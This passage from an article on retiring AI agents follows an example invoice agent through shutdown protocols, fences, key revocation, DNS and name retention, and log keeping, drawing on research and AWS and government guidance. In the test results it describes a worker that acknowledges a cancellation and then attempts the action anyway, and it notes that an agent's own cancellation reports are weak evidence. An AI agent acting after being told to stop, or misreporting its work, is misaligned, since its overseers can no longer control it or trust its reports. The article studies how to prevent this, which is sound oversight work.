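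They define a finished shutdown for one original grant of authority, such as finance's permission for the invoice agent to make payments. The shutdown is finished when no service in its scope can accept another action under that grant and there is a full account of the actions that services accepted before closing it off. Anything else that carried the authority, such as a task, token, message or timer, must have ended or moved to a different valid grant.

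The process starts with a permanent record that the grant has ended. From then on, nobody can issue new permissions under it, but permissions already issued still work. Each service that can carry out an action therefore installs a fence, a rule that rejects any new request under the old grant.

Suppose the company ends the grant at 10:00 and the payment service installs its fence at 10:05. A payment that the service accepts at 10:02 can go ahead, but the service must later issue a receipt for it. The service rejects a payment request that arrives at 10:06. It uses its own log to determine which requests came before the fence, so the two systems' clocks don't have to match.

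Messages in transit need separate treatment, because one service can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a message is still travelling between them. The protocol gives each message a unique number. The set of messages sent before the grant ended must exactly match the set known to have been accepted, rejected or expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

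For each shared agent, the protocol lists the minimal sets of grants that would be enough to let it run. The matching agent's list is {finance}, {purchasing}, so either grant is enough. If the payment agent needs approval from both finance and the treasury, its list has one entry, {finance, treasury}. When finance's grant ends, the payment agent has to stop. The matching agent can continue, but only after the system has checked purchasing's grant and recorded the switch. Without that record, the agent could keep finance's authority unnoticed while working for purchasing.

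A shutdown can be judged finished, unfinished because something is known to be live, or indeterminate because evidence is missing, but a timeout never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang used 17 cases to test a program that implements this protocol. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the test did besides cancelling | Late actions accepted |
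|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 2 |
| Ended the grant | 1 of 1 |
| Ended the grant and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart and against a process working from outdated information. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and rejected all 44 logs that the researchers had falsified.

The comparison clearly shows that the fence stops the late action, since the action and its timing were otherwise the same. The perfect scores show that the program follows its design, but the tests used dummy actions and no outside services, so they can't show that real payment services or mail providers offer suitable fences.

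The accompanying proofs also assume a complete list of the services that the old authority could reach, which an orphaned agent's new owner is unlikely to have. If a provider offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check what happened, the verdict may remain indeterminate permanently.

### Should sub-agents go first?

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that places every agent in a family tree. Retiring an agent removes its working directory and its grant, so nothing can run as that agent again. The system also retires any sub-agents it has, starting with the deepest. The log of past actions stays. A later step called collecting removes the agent's inbox and its own copy of its instructions.

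If sub-agents are retired before their parents and the shutdown fails halfway, every remaining agent still has a parent on record. If the parent went first, a crash could leave its sub-agents running with nothing above them. But a parent that is still active might start new sub-agents while the system is clearing the old ones. Zhu and Wang's protocol avoids this by ending the power to delegate before anything else. The safest order is probably to freeze delegation at the top and then retire agents from the bottom up.

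A strict family tree suits the payment agent but not the matching agent, which two departments rely on. The company would have to give purchasing its own copy or move the matching agent out of the tree beforehand. L3M has formal proofs of several properties, including that a new sub-agent never gets more authority than its parent. None of its seven main guarantees covers retirement, so the only argument for retiring the deepest agents first is that the mechanism makes sense.

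### An order for the invoice agent

| Step | For the invoice agent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner for the shutdown | The finance manager takes charge | Opinion |
| 2. Block triggers | The webhook stops accepting new bills | Mechanism |
| 3. Withdraw authority | The agent can't delegate any more, and its payment key soon stops working | Mechanism |
| 4. End running work | The payment service confirms what happened to each queued payment | Measurement |
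| 5. Remove inbound references | The company deletes the DNS record for invoices.foo.com | Measurement |
| 6. Hold the names | The company keeps foo-invoices and the email address | Measurement |
| 7. Release resources | The company deletes the server and the agent's memory | Mechanism |
| 8. Keep logs | Records of payments and approvals remain | Opinion |
| 9. Check for later activity | Somebody watches the old key, address and mailbox | Measurement |

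"Measurement" here means that researchers have observed the problem the step is meant to address. Khan observed the problem for step 4 in agent software, but the evidence for steps 5, 6 and 9 comes from websites, storage folders and packages. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these steps works on retired agents.

The first step is to name an owner, because a person has to make some of the decisions, such as whether to pay a bill that the agent had partly approved. Without an owner, the shutdown may stall with the webhook off but the payment key still valid. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends naming an owner for every agent and analyzing what depends on the agent before removing it.

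Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix suggests studying the agent's last 60 days of activity, according to IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. That would miss a supplier who bills once a year, so the finance manager should also check a full year of payments.

Next, the company blocks whatever can start the agent, including schedules and manual starts, and sends new mail to a person instead. If it revoked the payment key first, each new bill would still start a run that failed partway, and a supplier might receive an acknowledgement but no money. The webhook still needs to accept the payment service's confirmations, because jobs already under way depend on them.

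Once new bills have stopped coming in, the company can withdraw the agent's authority, starting with its power to create sub-agents and tokens. If the company waited for all work to finish first, the agent could keep delegating and the work might never end. Revoking the payment key immediately could interrupt a payment, so if the payment service allows it, the finance manager can limit the key to payments already approved and set a date for revoking it. Otherwise, staff may have to finish those payments by hand.

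The company has to revoke each key at the service that issued it, since deleting the agent's copy leaves other copies working. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have its own key, so the company can see which agent is running up charges. Separate keys also make retirement easier, because revoking one doesn't cut off other agents. Trust settings are easy to overlook. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight gives the example of a Google cloud setting that accepts logins from Microsoft's identity service. If that setting stays in place, the agent could still use its Microsoft identity to log in to Google systems.

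The remaining jobs now finish or reach their deadline. The finance manager should ask the payment service about each payment and treat it as unfinished if the answer is unclear, because the agent's report of a cancellation is weak evidence. This has to happen before the public address disappears, because confirmations sent there could otherwise get lost and somebody might pay the same bill twice.

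Once nothing needs to call back, the company deletes the DNS record and the agent card, and asks suppliers to remove the address from their systems. It must do this before it gives up foo-invoices, because otherwise the record would dangle and a stranger could claim the name. Before deleting the record, the company could have the address return a retirement notice for a few weeks, which would help it find callers it didn't know about.

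Some suppliers may have saved the cloud address itself, and the company can't edit their systems, so it should keep an empty resource under the name foo-invoices unless Microsoft will permanently block the name. It also needs to keep the email address, because outside services may send password resets there. If the company released either one too early, a stranger could claim it and reply to suppliers as the company. Old software can keep contacting an address for years.

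The company deletes the server, memory store and saved credentials only after these steps, because they may contain the best list of the agent's sub-agents, queued payments and outside accounts. If the company deleted them earlier, the finance manager would have to reconstruct that list from other people's records. Nobody seems to have compared companies that deleted these resources last with companies that deleted them first, so the evidence for this order is indirect.

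Logs come eighth because they are kept after everything else is gone, but somebody has to copy them to a safe place before step 7. If the only copy is on the agent's server, deleting the server destroys the record of who approved each payment.

The last step is to watch for later activity, which a check made right after step 4 would miss. The watch should last at least as long as the longest known cycle, which is a year for the supplier who bills annually. An attempt to use the old payment key means that a copy of the key still exists somewhere, while a request to the old address may mean only that a supplier's software is out of date.

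### When a fast shutdown breaks something

If a thief has the payment key, the company should revoke it immediately and deal with interrupted payments by hand. AWS recommends an emergency switch that revokes an agent's permissions and halts its work, separate from the procedure for planned retirements. In an emergency, the company should therefore withdraw the agent's authority first. The names and logs still need the same protection afterwards.

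Bourgault warns against a "pull the plug and see what happens" approach to a planned retirement. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's authority when ending it completely would cause significant loss, with notice periods that the parties agree on in advance. The invoice agent could keep reading and matching bills for a month while a person made the payments. This would remove the most dangerous permission on the first day and give everyone else time to adjust.

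An agent kept temporarily with reduced access can easily become another dormant agent if no end date is set. The company could prevent this by setting a date on which the remaining access expires unless somebody asks to extend it. Whoever asks then becomes responsible for the agent. The Asia-Pacific internet registry applied a similar default when it removed broken records whose holders hadn't responded.

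AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends flagging inactive agents automatically but letting their owners decide whether to retire them, because some useful agents rarely run. An orphaned agent has no owner to decide, so an unanswered alert should go to a manager or lead to suspension, which the company can reverse if the agent is still needed.

### Deleting data without losing the record

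The two practitioners in IT Brew's article disagree about how much to keep. Bourgault would deactivate the agent but keep its prompts, guardrails and reference material so that the company can bring it back quickly. Pocknell describes offboarding as cleaning up "almost as if the agent never existed". Both professional opinions have merit. Restoring the agent quickly is valuable if the new accounting software fails in its first week, but a thief could also use old data and credentials.

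Much of the conflict disappears if the company decides separately about each thing the agent leaves behind.

| What is left | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and tokens | Revoke them and delete the copies | A restored agent can get new ones |
| Instructions and settings | Archive them without credentials | They make a return possible but give no access |
| Memory | Delete it after a fixed period | It may contain suppliers' bank details |
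| Logs of actions and approvals | Keep them where no agent can change them | They explain past payments |
| Record of the agent's identity | Keep it, marked as retired | The logs refer to it |

The division isn't perfect, because logs can contain private data too. An invoice agent's log might include whole emails, which privacy rules may require the company to delete even if an auditor would like to see them. One compromise is to keep the date, amount, approver and outcome of each payment longer than the emails' text. Accounting and privacy laws vary by country, so the finance manager needs legal advice on how long to keep each.

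Agents shouldn't decide what happens to their own records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. The guidance is about running agents, but the rule also suits retirement, since a clean-up script could otherwise delete the evidence along with everything else.

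### What official and platform guidance covers

The joint guidance from these agencies, which include Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but none on retiring them. Several of its recommendations would still help. It advises organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. If every service enforced that last rule, removing the invoice agent's entry would cut off its access even if somebody had forgotten to revoke a key. The guidance also recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, which would leave fewer to revoke.

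AWS covers retirement more directly, with a lifecycle of five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. A deprecated agent keeps running but can't gain new integrations, so the number of dependants stops growing while the owner prepares the shutdown. AWS also recommends reviewing all agents every quarter and automating the decommissioning procedure.

AWS describes that procedure as removing resources, revoking permissions, updating the registry and notifying dependent systems, but it doesn't specify an order. A team that automated the steps in the order listed would delete the invoice agent's server while its payment key still worked, and would notify the suppliers last.
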